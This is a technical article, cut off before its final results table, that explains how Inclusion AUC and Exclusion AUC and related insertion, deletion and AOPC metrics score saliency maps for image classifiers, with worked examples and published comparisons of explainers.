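# Inclusion AUC and Exclusion AUC: scoring saliency maps by adding and removing image regions

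## Saliency maps and the problem of checking them

Inclusion AUC and Exclusion AUC are two scores for judging saliency maps. A saliency map, usually viewed as a heatmap over an image, gives each pixel or patch a number meant to show how much it mattered to an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories such as "goldfish" or "truck". To calculate Inclusion AUC, an evaluator hides the image, restores its parts from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and records the prediction along the way. For Exclusion AUC, the evaluator starts with the full image and removes the highest-ranked parts first. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the prediction against the share of the image added or removed. If the map ranks the parts accurately, the prediction should recover early as parts are added, giving a large Inclusion AUC, and collapse early as they are removed,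 giving a small Exclusion AUC.

Researchers turned to scores of this sort because they had many ways of producing saliency maps and no answer key to mark them against.

### What a classifier outputs

Modern image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled pictures. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a typical one, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Given a new image, such a network computes one raw number per class, the class score or logit, and a higher logit means stronger evidence for that class. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits into class probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

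$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The class with the highest probability is the top-1 class, the one a user normally takes as the classifier's answer.

An evaluator's results depend on which of these outputs they track. If the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for car, the probability of cat is 0.67. If covering a patch of the image then lowers only the dog logit, to −1, the probability of cat rises to 0.84, even though its own logit is unchanged and cat was already the top-1 class. A class's probability can rise just because the logits of other classes fall, which is why Simonyan and colleagues used logits when they generated images to represent a class.

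### Ways of producing a map

An explainer is a method that produces a saliency map for one prediction on one image. Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient, which is the rate at which the class's logit changes when a pixel's value changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. They reasoned from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters to the score. The gradient gives the weights of the linear function that best approximates the network near the given image. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, objected that the gradient of a truly linear classifier is the same for every image, so it cannot show what mattered in a particular one.

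Gradient maps also tend to look like static. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that this is because the gradient fluctuates sharply over changes too small for a person to notice. Their explainer, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of some 50 copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), addresses saturation. Once a feature has pushed a logit about as high as it will go, small changes to the feature barely change the logit, so the gradient is close to zero even though the feature matters a great deal. The method therefore adds up gradients along a path of intermediate images, from a reference image (often plain black) to the real one, and multiplies each pixel's total by how much that pixel changed between the two.

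Grad-CAM uses the activations of a late layer of the network, which form a coarse grid for each feature the layer has learned to detect. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, then adds the grids together. The resulting map highlights smooth regions, whereas a plain gradient map highlights scattered pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP starts with the output score and distributes it backwards through the layers to the pixels, according to how much each unit contributed, keeping the total constant at every layer.

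Other explainers change the image and measure how the network's output responds, without using the network's internals. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one patch at a time and records how far the class score falls. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers many patches at once. It runs the classifier on several thousand randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the class probability high.

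KernelSHAP and FastSHAP both estimate Shapley values. The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is a weighted average of how much the winnings grow when that player joins each possible subset of the other players. For a saliency map, the players are image regions and the winnings are the classifier's output. There are too many subsets to test them all, since even the 14 by 14 grid of squares used in *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) has about $10^{59}$. KernelSHAP samples some subsets and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, separately for every image. FastSHAP trains a second network that estimates the values in one pass. On 1,000 photographs, KernelSHAP took about 18 hours, while FastSHAP took under three seconds after about two and a half hours of training.

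In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 explanation methods that simulate removing part of the input, including occlusion, RISE and KernelSHAP. These methods make their maps with a procedure similar to the test later used to score them.

### Why looking at the map does not settle the matter

Different explainers produce visibly different maps for the same photograph and classifier. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compared three explainers. Occlusion marked broad areas, Integrated Gradients marked scattered pixels as evidence for or against the class, and LRP marked whole features.

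The obvious way to choose is by eye, and for some years that was normal practice. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images to see whether the highlights fell on the object and whether the map moved when they switched to another class in the same picture. They acknowledged that the scattered dots in a raw gradient map might be an accident of the method or an accurate record of pixels that the network depends on. In the second case, a tidier map is a worse explanation. They also warned about explainers that multiply the gradient by the image itself. This makes the map crisper, but a sharp edge in the photograph can then appear in the map even if the gradient has no edge there. If the image format encodes black as zero, such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier relies on the ball.

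Sundararajan, Taly and Yan noted that an odd-looking map can result from quirks of the data, the network or the explainer, and said that their axioms (conditions that any reasonable explainer ought to meet) rule out only the last. In most of machine learning, outputs can be checked against a labelled test set. But Samek and colleagues explained in their review that an expert could write down the correct saliency map only by already understanding how the network reaches its decisions, which is the knowledge the map was meant to supply.

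### Finding the object and explaining the prediction

People can, however, say where the objects are, and large image collections come with hand-drawn boxes or outlines. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) used these annotations in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* for a test they named the pointing game. The evaluator picks a category present in the image, produces a map for it and finds the map's highest point. The point counts as a hit if it lies on or within 15 pixels of an object of that category, and otherwise as a miss. The score is the proportion of hits in each category, averaged over categories.

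The game takes little computation and leaves the image intact, so unnatural alterations can't distort the classifier's output. Its scores need a baseline, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Zhang and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection, and 27.7% on COCO, which has more crowded scenes. They therefore reported results separately for difficult images, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the picture and shares it with at least one other category. On these images, pointing at the centre scored 42.6% and 19.4% respectively.

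Hits and misses are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues showed a failure in which the map for "sink" peaked on the faucet. Faucets and sinks usually appear together, so a classifier trained on such pictures may well recognise sinks by their faucets. The pointing game records a miss whether or not the classifier does this. Petsiuk and colleagues made the general point with the example of a car driving along a road. If the classifier labelled the image "car" partly because of the road, a correct map has to mark the road, but a comparison with the box around the car will count that as an error.

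Localisation is how well a map matches the place where a person would point, and faithfulness is how well it matches what the classifier relied on. The two coincide when the classifier relies on the object itself, and Petsiuk and colleagues assumed that it does when they kept the pointing game as a secondary check. But people often consult a map to find out whether the classifier relies on the object. In a photograph of class "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's explainer highlighted a spoon and not the jar of sauce. They blurred each in turn and found that hiding the spoon lowered the score more. They also looked through some of the training pictures for that class and saw more spoons than jars. Scoring the map against a box around the sauce would have penalised it, even though it showed something true and useful about the classifier. For the same reason, Fong and Vedaldi did not expect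 their explainer to do especially well at pointing.

### Testing by intervention

Inclusion AUC and Exclusion AUC use the same idea as the check on the spoon. If a region drove the prediction, removing it should change the prediction. Covert and colleagues connect this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that are alike in every respect but one. Images fit the method imperfectly because a classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a removed region has to be replaced with something else. This replacement is called the fill, and much of the history of these scores is about trying to find a harmless one.

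Bach and colleagues began with black-and-white handwritten digits, where the problem hardly arises. They scaled the pixels to run from −1 to 1 and "flipped" a pixel by multiplying it by −1, which swaps ink and background. On 1,011 threes and 983 fours, flipping the pixels that LRP scored highest made the prediction for the correct digit fall sharply, while flipping pixels with scores near zero made it fall only slowly. They also ran the test on background pixels alone. The blank space to the left of a three distinguishes it from an eight. LRP had given that space high scores, and flipping it turned threes into eights. If the map had been checked against an outline of the digit, these background scores would have counted as errors.

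The later scores developed from this experiment, called pixel flipping. The paper that introduced it expresses doubt that the method would carry over to photographs, because their pixels have no natural opposites. It notes that a grey box may hide a flower but will do little to hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, applied the test to colour photographs and called it region perturbation. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, until they had replaced about 16% of the image. They ran this on 5,040 images from each of three collections, and repeated it ten times to reduce the effect of chance in the random colours. For comparison, they also replaced squares in random order, since replacing enough squares will lower the prediction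 even if the map is uninformative. In their view, a heatmap shows what the classifier relies on and need not match human intuition or highlight the object.

Two years later, Fong and Vedaldi used removal to find saliency maps. They searched for the smallest area whose removal makes the class score collapse (the deletion game) or the smallest area that keeps the score up (the preservation game). They also used the same kind of edit to test other people's maps. For a photograph of a truck, the explainer that had won Zhang and colleagues' pointing game highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. This is only one picture, and a probability can rise because the score of a competing class has fallen, but the result is hard to reconcile with a map that marks the bumper as important evidence for "truck".

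When Fong and Vedaldi's search used a constant colour as fill, it sometimes lowered the score without hiding the object. In one photograph it left a pole visible and drew sharp, unnatural marks in the sky, and the classifier still failed. Such an image is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data, and a network's output on it may be erratic. Because the procedure searched for the largest drop it could find, it was far more likely to produce such images than a test that removes regions in a fixed order. Still, a drop in the score does not by itself prove that evidence has been removed. In response, Fong and Vedaldi switched to blur as their main fill and made the search prefer smooth, simple shapes.

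Petsiuk and colleagues established insertion and deletion, the two scores that most later work uses. Both track the probability that the original classifier gives its predicted class as pixels change. Insertion begins with a blurred copy of the image and restores the true pixels, while deletion replaces pixels with a constant value. The older name, "pixel flipping", is still in use, often for methods that don't flip pixels. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* used it for setting pixels or whole segments to zero in 70 chest X-rays, and the 2020 review by Samek and colleagues used it for a procedure that fills each gap with content that plausibly matches its surroundings.

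Jethani and colleagues use the names Inclusion AUC and Exclusion AUC in their work on FastSHAP. They kept both directions of the test but replaced the original classifier with an evaluation model, a separate network trained to predict the classifier's output from partly masked images, so its training covers images with missing regions. In their main results, the curve tracks how often the evaluation model's top-1 class matches the one the original classifier gave for the full image. The curve describes the evaluation model directly, and it applies to the original classifier only as far as the evaluation model has learned to reproduce that classifier's output from partial images.

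## How Inclusion AUC and Exclusion AUC are calculated

Both curves record the output of the evaluation model, so an evaluator has to train that model before scoring any saliency map. Sorting the regions, hiding or revealing them, and measuring the area under each curve are simpler, but each step involves a choice that can change the score.

### Training the evaluation model

Jethani and colleagues divide each 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 squares, each 16 by 16 pixels. A mask $s$ is a list of 196 ones and zeros, where a one means the square stays visible. To make a training example, they take an image $x$, draw a mask uniformly at random from all possible masks, and overwrite the hidden squares with a value that no real pixel has, so the network can distinguish a hidden square from a black one.

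The original classifier $f$ receives the full image, and the evaluation model receives the masked version, $m(x,s)$. Training adjusts the evaluation model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\big\|\,p_{\mathrm{eval}}(\cdot \mid m(x,s))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training images and random masks. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f\|p)=\sum_y f_y \log (f_y/p_y)$, measures how far the probabilities $p$ are from the probabilities $f$, and is zero only if they are identical. Training doesn't use the correct labels, so if the classifier mistakes a truck for a bus, the evaluation model learns to predict a bus too.

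Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss reaches its minimum when

$$p_{\mathrm{eval}}(y \mid m(x,s)) = \mathbb{E}\big[f_y(X) \mid X_s = x_s\big]$$

The right-hand side is the classifier's average output over all images that match $x$ in the visible squares. If a mask leaves only a strip of blue sky, the ideal evaluation model gives the classifier's average prediction for images with that strip in the same place, which might be split between aeroplane and bird. A region is therefore important if it narrows down what the classifier would predict for the whole picture. Jethani and colleagues describe this as dependence on the information in a feature, as opposed to algebraic dependence on the feature. The distinction matters when features are correlated. If collars appear only on dogs, a collar carries information about the prediction "dog" even if the classifier doesn't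 use the collar's pixels in its calculation.

When every mask is equally likely, most masks show about half of the image. Drawing a mask this way amounts to tossing a fair coin for each of the 196 squares, so the number of visible squares averages 98, with a standard deviation of 7. A mask that shows a tenth of the squares lies 11 standard deviations below the average, so training will practically never produce one. Both curves include such images, so after a finite training run the evaluation model has to extrapolate near both ends of each curve. FastSHAP relies on a similar network, the surrogate model, which Jethani and colleagues trained with the same loss but a different mix of masks. Masks with one visible square turn up about 49 times as often in that mix as masks with 98. In theory the mix makes no difference, because the loss has the same minimum for any distribution that covers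 all masks.

### From a saliency map to a curve

Jethani and colleagues scored their maps on 1,000 images. They ran the original classifier on each full image and used its top-1 class as the label, whether or not it was correct. Each explainer then produced a map for that class. FastSHAP and KernelSHAP give one value per grid square. The gradient-based explainers produce finer maps, so the team added up the importance values inside each square.

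If a map contains negative values, evidence for and against the class can cancel out in that sum. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a paper on an explainer for the VMamba family of image classifiers, instead ranks single pixels by absolute value. A pixel that counts heavily against the class then ranks near the top, and removing it early can raise the prediction.

Sorting discards everything in the map except the order of the regions. Suppose one map gives four regions the values 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and another gives the same regions 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. The first map assigns nearly all the importance to one region, while the second spreads it about equally. Both maps get the same Inclusion AUC and the same Exclusion AUC because they rank the regions in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Learn to Rank* to train an explainer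 directly on insertion and deletion.

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ regions, $T_k$ the $k$ highest-ranked ones, and $v(S)$ the recorded output when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The curves are then

$$\text{inclusion: } v(T_k), \qquad \text{exclusion: } v(N \setminus T_k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, n$$

The horizontal axis is the share $k/n$, which runs from 0 to 100%, so the area under the curve is also its average height.

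In the main results of Jethani and colleagues, $v$ is top-1 agreement with the label, so the curve for a single image consists of zeros and ones, and it can return to one if the top prediction matches the label again at a later step. Averaging over the 1,000 images gives a smooth curve that shows the share of images whose top prediction matches the label at each step. Samek and colleagues note in their 2020 review that a pixel-flipping curve can describe one example or the average over a dataset. With top-1 agreement, the single-image curve gives little information, since its area is just the proportion of steps at which the top prediction matched the label.

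When every square is hidden, the evaluation model receives the same input for every image, so it always gives the same answer. CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the two image collections that Jethani and colleagues used, have ten classes each, so agreement at this end of the averaged curve should be about 10% if the labels are evenly spread. When every square is visible, agreement should be close to 100%, with any shortfall coming from full images on which the two networks differ.

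Top-1 agreement also misses changes in probability that don't change the top class, such as a fall from 0.99 to 0.60. In an appendix, Jethani and colleagues repeated the test with the log-odds of the predicted class, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and found roughly the same ordering of explainers. Log-odds have no upper limit, so images on which the network is extremely confident weigh heavily in the average. A probability of 0.90 corresponds to log-odds of 2.2, one of 0.99 to 4.6 and one of 0.999 to 6.9. FastSHAP's Exclusion AUC on Imagenette is 0.51 in top-1 agreement and 7.98 in log-odds, but these values are on different scales.

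### A worked example

Suppose a map ranks four regions from 1 (most important) to 4 (least important), and the evaluator tracks the probability of the predicted class.

| Step | Visible during exclusion | Probability | Visible during inclusion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.90 | none | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 0.20 | 1, 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.10 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.88 |
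| 4 | none | 0.05 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.90 |

The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and measures the area underneath. For the values $h_0, \dots, h_n$ it gives

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{h_0}{2} + h_1 + \dots + h_{n-1} + \frac{h_n}{2}\right)$$

The Exclusion AUC is $(0.45 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.025)/4 = 0.319$, and the Inclusion AUC is $(0.025 + 0.45 + 0.75 + 0.88 + 0.45)/4 = 0.639$.

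Measuring top-1 agreement instead would give different values for the same images. If the predicted class stays on top as long as its probability is at least 0.40, the exclusion values become 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the inclusion values become 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The exclusion area is then 0.375 and the inclusion area is 0.875.

The rule for calculating the area also matters when there are few steps. Schinagl and colleagues average the values from step 1 onwards, leaving out the starting image, which would give an exclusion score of 0.213 in the example. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) also starts its pixel-flipping curve after the first removal. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, divide the sum of all $n+1$ values by $n$, which would give 0.438. The two results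 differ by $h_0/n$, or 0.225 for four regions. With 196 regions and a probability as the model output, the difference can't exceed about 0.005, so the choice of rule rarely matters in practice, but it will be noticeable to anyone checking a published formula on a small example.

### Insertion, deletion and the area over the curve

Petsiuk and colleagues give deletion and insertion as two short algorithms for a single image, each with a setting for the number of pixels to change per step. For deletion:

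1. Record the classifier's probability for the predicted class on the full image.
2. Set the next batch of pixels, in order of importance, to zero and record the probability again.
3. Repeat until every pixel is zero, then take the area under the recorded probabilities, plotted against the share of steps completed.

For insertion, the evaluator starts with a blurred image and restores one batch of original pixels per step until the image is intact. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the blur because sharp-edged patches can create false evidence. For deletion, they chose a constant because a classifier can often still recognize what a small blur covers.

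"Zero" needs a definition because the colour it represents depends on whether the input is normalised. In the VMamba networks that Kakati and Puhan tested, zero is the mean colour in the normalised input but black in raw pixel values.

Samek and colleagues, in their region-perturbation test, measured the space above the curve instead of the space below it. They named the removal order "most relevant first", or MoRF, and called the score the area over the MoRF perturbation curve, or AOPC:

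$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big) \right\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the score of the predicted class, $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. AOPC is the average fall in the score, so higher is better. In the worked example, the curve followed to the end has an average height of 0.35, which gives an AOPC of $0.90 - 0.35 = 0.55$. For a fixed set of images and steps, ranking explainers from highest to lowest AOPC always gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest average height of the exclusion curve.

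Samek and colleagues stopped the curve after $L = 100$ squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared about the order of the relevant regions and not about how a map sorts the irrelevant ones. A map that finds the top few regions can therefore order the rest at random without getting a worse score. A full Exclusion AUC also depends on the order of the remaining regions.

| | Inclusion and Exclusion AUC | Insertion and deletion | AOPC |
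|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Jethani and colleagues | Petsiuk and colleagues | Samek and colleagues |
| Network queried | Evaluation model | Original classifier | Original classifier |
| Output recorded | Top-1 agreement, or log-odds | Probability of the predicted class | Score of the predicted class |
| Region | Square of 16 by 16 pixels | Pixel, several per step | Square of 9 by 9 pixels |
| Fill | Special mask value | Blurred start for insertion, constant for deletion | Random colours |
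| Share of image changed | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 15.7% |
| Better score | High inclusion, low exclusion | High insertion, low deletion | High |

Because of these differences, numbers from different columns can't be compared. The same map could have a deletion score of 0.11 and an Exclusion AUC of 0.51, because the probability of a class can fall a long way before that class stops being the top prediction, and because the two procedures test different networks on different images.

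### Reversing the ranking

An evaluator can also remove the least relevant regions first (LeRF). If the map is good, the prediction should then stay high for as long as possible. Blücher and colleagues call the two orders "most influential first" and "least influential first".

LeRF removal produces the same images as inclusion, in reverse order. In the worked example, all four regions are visible at first, and removing them in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 leaves regions 1, 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 1, and finally none. The probabilities are 0.90, 0.88, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.05, which is the inclusion curve read from right to left, so the area is again 0.639.

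The general argument is short. Let $\pi$ be a ranking and $\pi^r$ its reverse. The first $k$ regions of $\pi^r$ are the last $k$ of $\pi$, so removing them leaves the first $n-k$ of $\pi$ visible. The exclusion curve of $\pi^r$ at step $k$ therefore has the height $v(T_{n-k})$, which is the height of the inclusion curve of $\pi$ at step $n-k$. A mirror image has the same area, so

$$\text{Inclusion AUC}(\pi) = \text{Exclusion AUC}(\pi^r)$$

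Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) cite the same identity as a reason not to report LeRF removal separately in *READ*, a paper on an explainer for video classifiers.

The identity holds only if both curves use the same network, record the same output and cover the whole range from 0 to 100%. The area rule must treat the two ends alike, as the trapezoid rule does. The fill must also be the same in both directions and depend only on which regions are hidden, not on the order in which they were hidden. Random colours meet this last condition on average over many draws. The protocol of Jethani and colleagues meets it by using one evaluation model and one mask value for both curves, and Schinagl and colleagues also use a single reference image for both directions. The original insertion and deletion metrics do not meet it because, when half the pixels remain, insertion shows them against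 a blurred background and deletion against a constant one.

In a random ranking, every order of the regions is equally likely, so the reverse of a random ranking is also random. The expected Inclusion AUC of a random ranking therefore equals its expected Exclusion AUC, and the expected difference is zero.

For example, an image might have two regions, A and B, with a probability of 0.90 when both are visible, 0.60 with only A, 0.20 with only B and 0.10 with neither. The ranking A, B has an Inclusion AUC of 0.55 and an Exclusion AUC of 0.35. The ranking B, A has an Inclusion AUC of 0.35 and an Exclusion AUC of 0.55. Choosing between the two rankings at random, with equal probability, gives an expected value of 0.45 for both scores.

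The value 0.45 depends on the image, the network and the fill, since it averages the output over all possible sets of visible regions, size by size. An Exclusion AUC of 0.40 could therefore be much better than chance on one classifier and worse than chance on another. Accordingly, Samek and colleagues plotted AOPC relative to random orderings, and Blücher and colleagues define their random baseline as the expected area over uniformly random orders.

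The difference for a random ranking can be nonzero simply because of how the test is set up. When Trędowicz and colleagues tested a small video classifier, their random control's insertion area minus its MoRF deletion area was between −0.018 and −0.032, depending on the dataset and on whether they ranked frames, patches or both. Their choice of steps is probably the cause. They revealed or removed 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 14/16 of the clip, so only insertion includes a clip with 1/16 visible, and only deletion includes one with 15/16 visible. If the probability for random selections is 0.42 higher with 15/16 visible than with 1/16, this mismatch alone produces a difference of −0.03.

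### Combining the two scores

The random-ranking result gives a natural way to merge the scores. Let $R$ be the expected area for a random ranking. An informative map should have an Inclusion AUC above $R$ and an Exclusion AUC below it. Adding the two margins removes $R$:

$$(\text{Inclusion} - R) + (R - \text{Exclusion}) = \text{Inclusion} - \text{Exclusion}$$

The evaluator doesn't have to estimate $R$, and a score of zero now means "no better than random" for every network and fill that satisfies the conditions above. The score in the worked example is $0.639 - 0.319 = 0.320$.

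Blücher and colleagues call the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves the symmetric relevance gain. They introduced it because the rankings of explainers changed with the fill and the removal order, and they report that it gives consistent rankings across 40 ways of hiding regions. Kakati and Puhan also subtract the MoRF area from the LeRF area. The LeRF area equals the inclusion area by the reversal identity, so symmetric relevance gain equals inclusion AUC minus exclusion AUC if both directions use the same fill and network.

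Schinagl and colleagues report the difference in two forms. The first is insertion minus deletion, based on the probability of the target class. The second uses top-1 accuracy and subtracts the area for removing the highest-ranked regions ("Positive") from the area for removing the lowest-ranked ones ("Negative"). For the predicted class, the second form is close to Inclusion AUC minus Exclusion AUC as Jethani and colleagues define them, except that it is computed with the original classifier.

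Subtraction is less meaningful for the original insertion and deletion scores because the random baselines for the blurred start and the constant fill do not cancel. Petsiuk and colleagues found that starting from a blur raised the insertion scores of all the methods they tried. A random ranking would probably benefit too, so a positive difference is weak evidence that a map beats chance unless the evaluator also scores a random ranking the same way.

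The identity can also help check published numbers. In the top-1 results of Jethani and colleagues, all eight explainers have a higher Inclusion AUC than Exclusion AUC on both image collections, as expected of maps that carry some information. In their log-odds results, all 16 comparisons are reversed. On Imagenette, SmoothGrad has an Inclusion AUC of 0.73 and an Exclusion AUC of 0.72 in top-1 agreement, much like a random ranking, but 4.47 and 11.19 in log-odds. If both log-odds curves came from the same network and fill, over the full range of steps, removing SmoothGrad's least important squares first would have hurt the prediction far more than removing its most important ones first. Such an effect seems unlikely in all eight explainers. More plausibly, the two log-odds areas differ in some detail of their calculation. Each column can still rank explainers, but subtracting one column from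 the other would be a mistake.

A combined score also doesn't show how much each AUC contributed to it. A map with an Inclusion AUC of 0.80 and an Exclusion AUC of 0.48 has the same difference, 0.32, as the map in the worked example. This map is better at identifying regions sufficient for the prediction, while the map in the worked example is better at identifying regions whose removal destroys it. Jethani and colleagues kept the scores separate and looked for explainers that do well on both.

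### Adjusting for the start and end values

The predicted probability can fall further on images where the classifier is more confident. If every probability in the worked example were half as large, the Exclusion AUC would fall from 0.319 to 0.159. The score would look twice as good, even though each region would account for the same proportion of the prediction.

To correct for this, an evaluator can rescale each curve so that the fully hidden image counts as zero and the full image as one:

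$$\text{normalised AUC} = \frac{\text{AUC} - v(\varnothing)}{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}$$

In the example, the Exclusion AUC becomes $(0.319 - 0.05)/0.85 = 0.316$, and the halved version also gives 0.316. The Inclusion AUC becomes 0.693, and the difference between the two AUCs grows from 0.320 to 0.376.

On a single image, normalisation can't change which of two explainers scores better, provided that the full image has the higher value. All explainers share the same start and end images, so the formula shifts and scales their scores equally. Normalisation can change the ranking in an average over many images, because it gives more weight to images with a small gap between the two ends. This weighting is a weakness because small changes in the prediction then have large effects. If the full image has a probability of 0.30 and the hidden one 0.25, a change of 0.05 moves the normalised curve by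 a full unit. If the fill raises the prediction above its original value, the denominator becomes negative and a good map gets a bad score. An evaluator has to exclude such images or normalise the averaged curve instead.

AOPC makes only half of this correction, because it subtracts the value of the intact image but does not divide by the range. Samek and colleagues could not have used an end value shared by all explainers, because each explainer has removed different squares when 15.7% of the image is gone.

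### The cost in model calls

A curve with $K$ steps needs $K+1$ calls to the network. If the inclusion and exclusion curves use the same fill, they share the full image and the fully hidden image, so the pair needs $2K$ calls. Recording a value after each of the 196 squares therefore takes 392 calls per map, or 392,000 for one explainer on 1,000 images.

Changing one pixel at a time would be far slower than the batches Petsiuk and colleagues use, since a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. With 224 pixels per batch, for example, deletion and insertion together would take 449 calls to the classifier, fewer than the 8,000 masked images they used to produce one RISE map for ResNet-50. Kakati and Puhan change 10% of the pixels at a time, which requires only 20 different images for both orders. But about 5,000 pixels then change together, and their order within the batch has no effect on the score.

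When the fill is random, repeating the test adds to the computation. Samek and colleagues' region-perturbation test uses 5,040 images, 100 steps and ten repeats, which requires about five million model calls for each explainer on each image collection. They report a running time of roughly 36 hours for two configurations on a workstation with 20 processor cores, and they chose the number of images with that in mind.

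Schinagl and colleagues compute the two areas during training, because they train their explainer on them. They judged that the full sequence of steps would take too much computation, so they sampled a few steps per image. They compared 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps and found that the trained explainer's insertion score improved up to 16 steps and hardly at all beyond that.

Inclusion AUC and Exclusion AUC also require training the evaluation model. Jethani and colleagues report that the surrogate model, which is trained in a very similar way, took 73 minutes to train on Imagenette and about six hours on CIFAR-10, using one graphics processor. The evaluation model is trained once per classifier and then used for every explainer, every image and both curves. Jethani and colleagues wanted to avoid the older alternative of training a separate model on each set of remaining features.

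## Scores of explainers on real image classifiers

Most published scores come from comparisons of explainers. Researchers use several methods to produce maps for the same trained classifier and photographs, then rank the methods by average score. The earliest comparisons used convolutional networks. Those from 2026 also cover vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process all the patches together.

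### Two early comparisons

Samek and colleagues compared LRP, the plain gradient, and deconvolution, a method that runs a network's layers in reverse to project an output back onto the pixels. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes. In each test, they replaced the first 100 squares. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. On SUN397, the gradient did worse than a random order.

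The gradient ranked third among the explainers on SUN397, but it did not beat the random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the classifier being trained only on MIT Places, which made its gradients less reliable on the less similar SUN397 photographs. On MIT Places, the gradient did beat the random order, at least over the first squares. All the explainers had a smaller lead over random on scenes than on ImageNet, which the team attributes to cluttered scenes having evidence for their class almost everywhere.

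The team included most of the inventors of LRP, but they argue that the test doesn't favour their method, because the test assumes only that a good map ranks pixels by relevance. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, they found that AOPC rose with the network's accuracy during training. A difference in AOPC between two classifiers may therefore come from the classifiers rather than the explainers.

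Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE on the ImageNet validation set with two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and the older VGG16. LIME, a competing method, hides random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs.

| Explainer | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
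| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE has the best score in every column. Its standard deviation over three runs was 0.0025 for VGG16 deletion and smaller elsewhere. This variation comes from drawing new random masks, and a different sample of photographs could change the scores more. RISE leads LIME on VGG16 deletion by only 0.003, which is too small a difference to tell which is better.

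The deletion score also somewhat favors RISE, because RISE makes its maps by darkening pixels to zero, much as deletion does. Insertion is a more independent test because it starts from a blurred image, and RISE's lead is wider there.

Petsiuk and colleagues say the scores are better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier. The insertion scores are better for ResNet50, but all four explainers have better deletion scores on VGG16. If VGG16 gives lower probabilities, both of its curves would be lower, which would improve its deletion scores and worsen its insertion scores even if the maps were equally good.

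### FastSHAP and its rivals

Jethani and colleagues compared eight explainers on 1,000 images from each of two collections, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, using a ResNet-50 classifier for each. The table includes two versions of KernelSHAP. The plain version fills hidden squares with zeros, while KernelSHAP-S uses the surrogate model, a network trained on masked images. DeepSHAP is a faster approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, and CXPlain is a trained explainer that doesn't use Shapley values. The last column for each collection is Inclusion AUC minus Exclusion AUC, calculated from the published figures.

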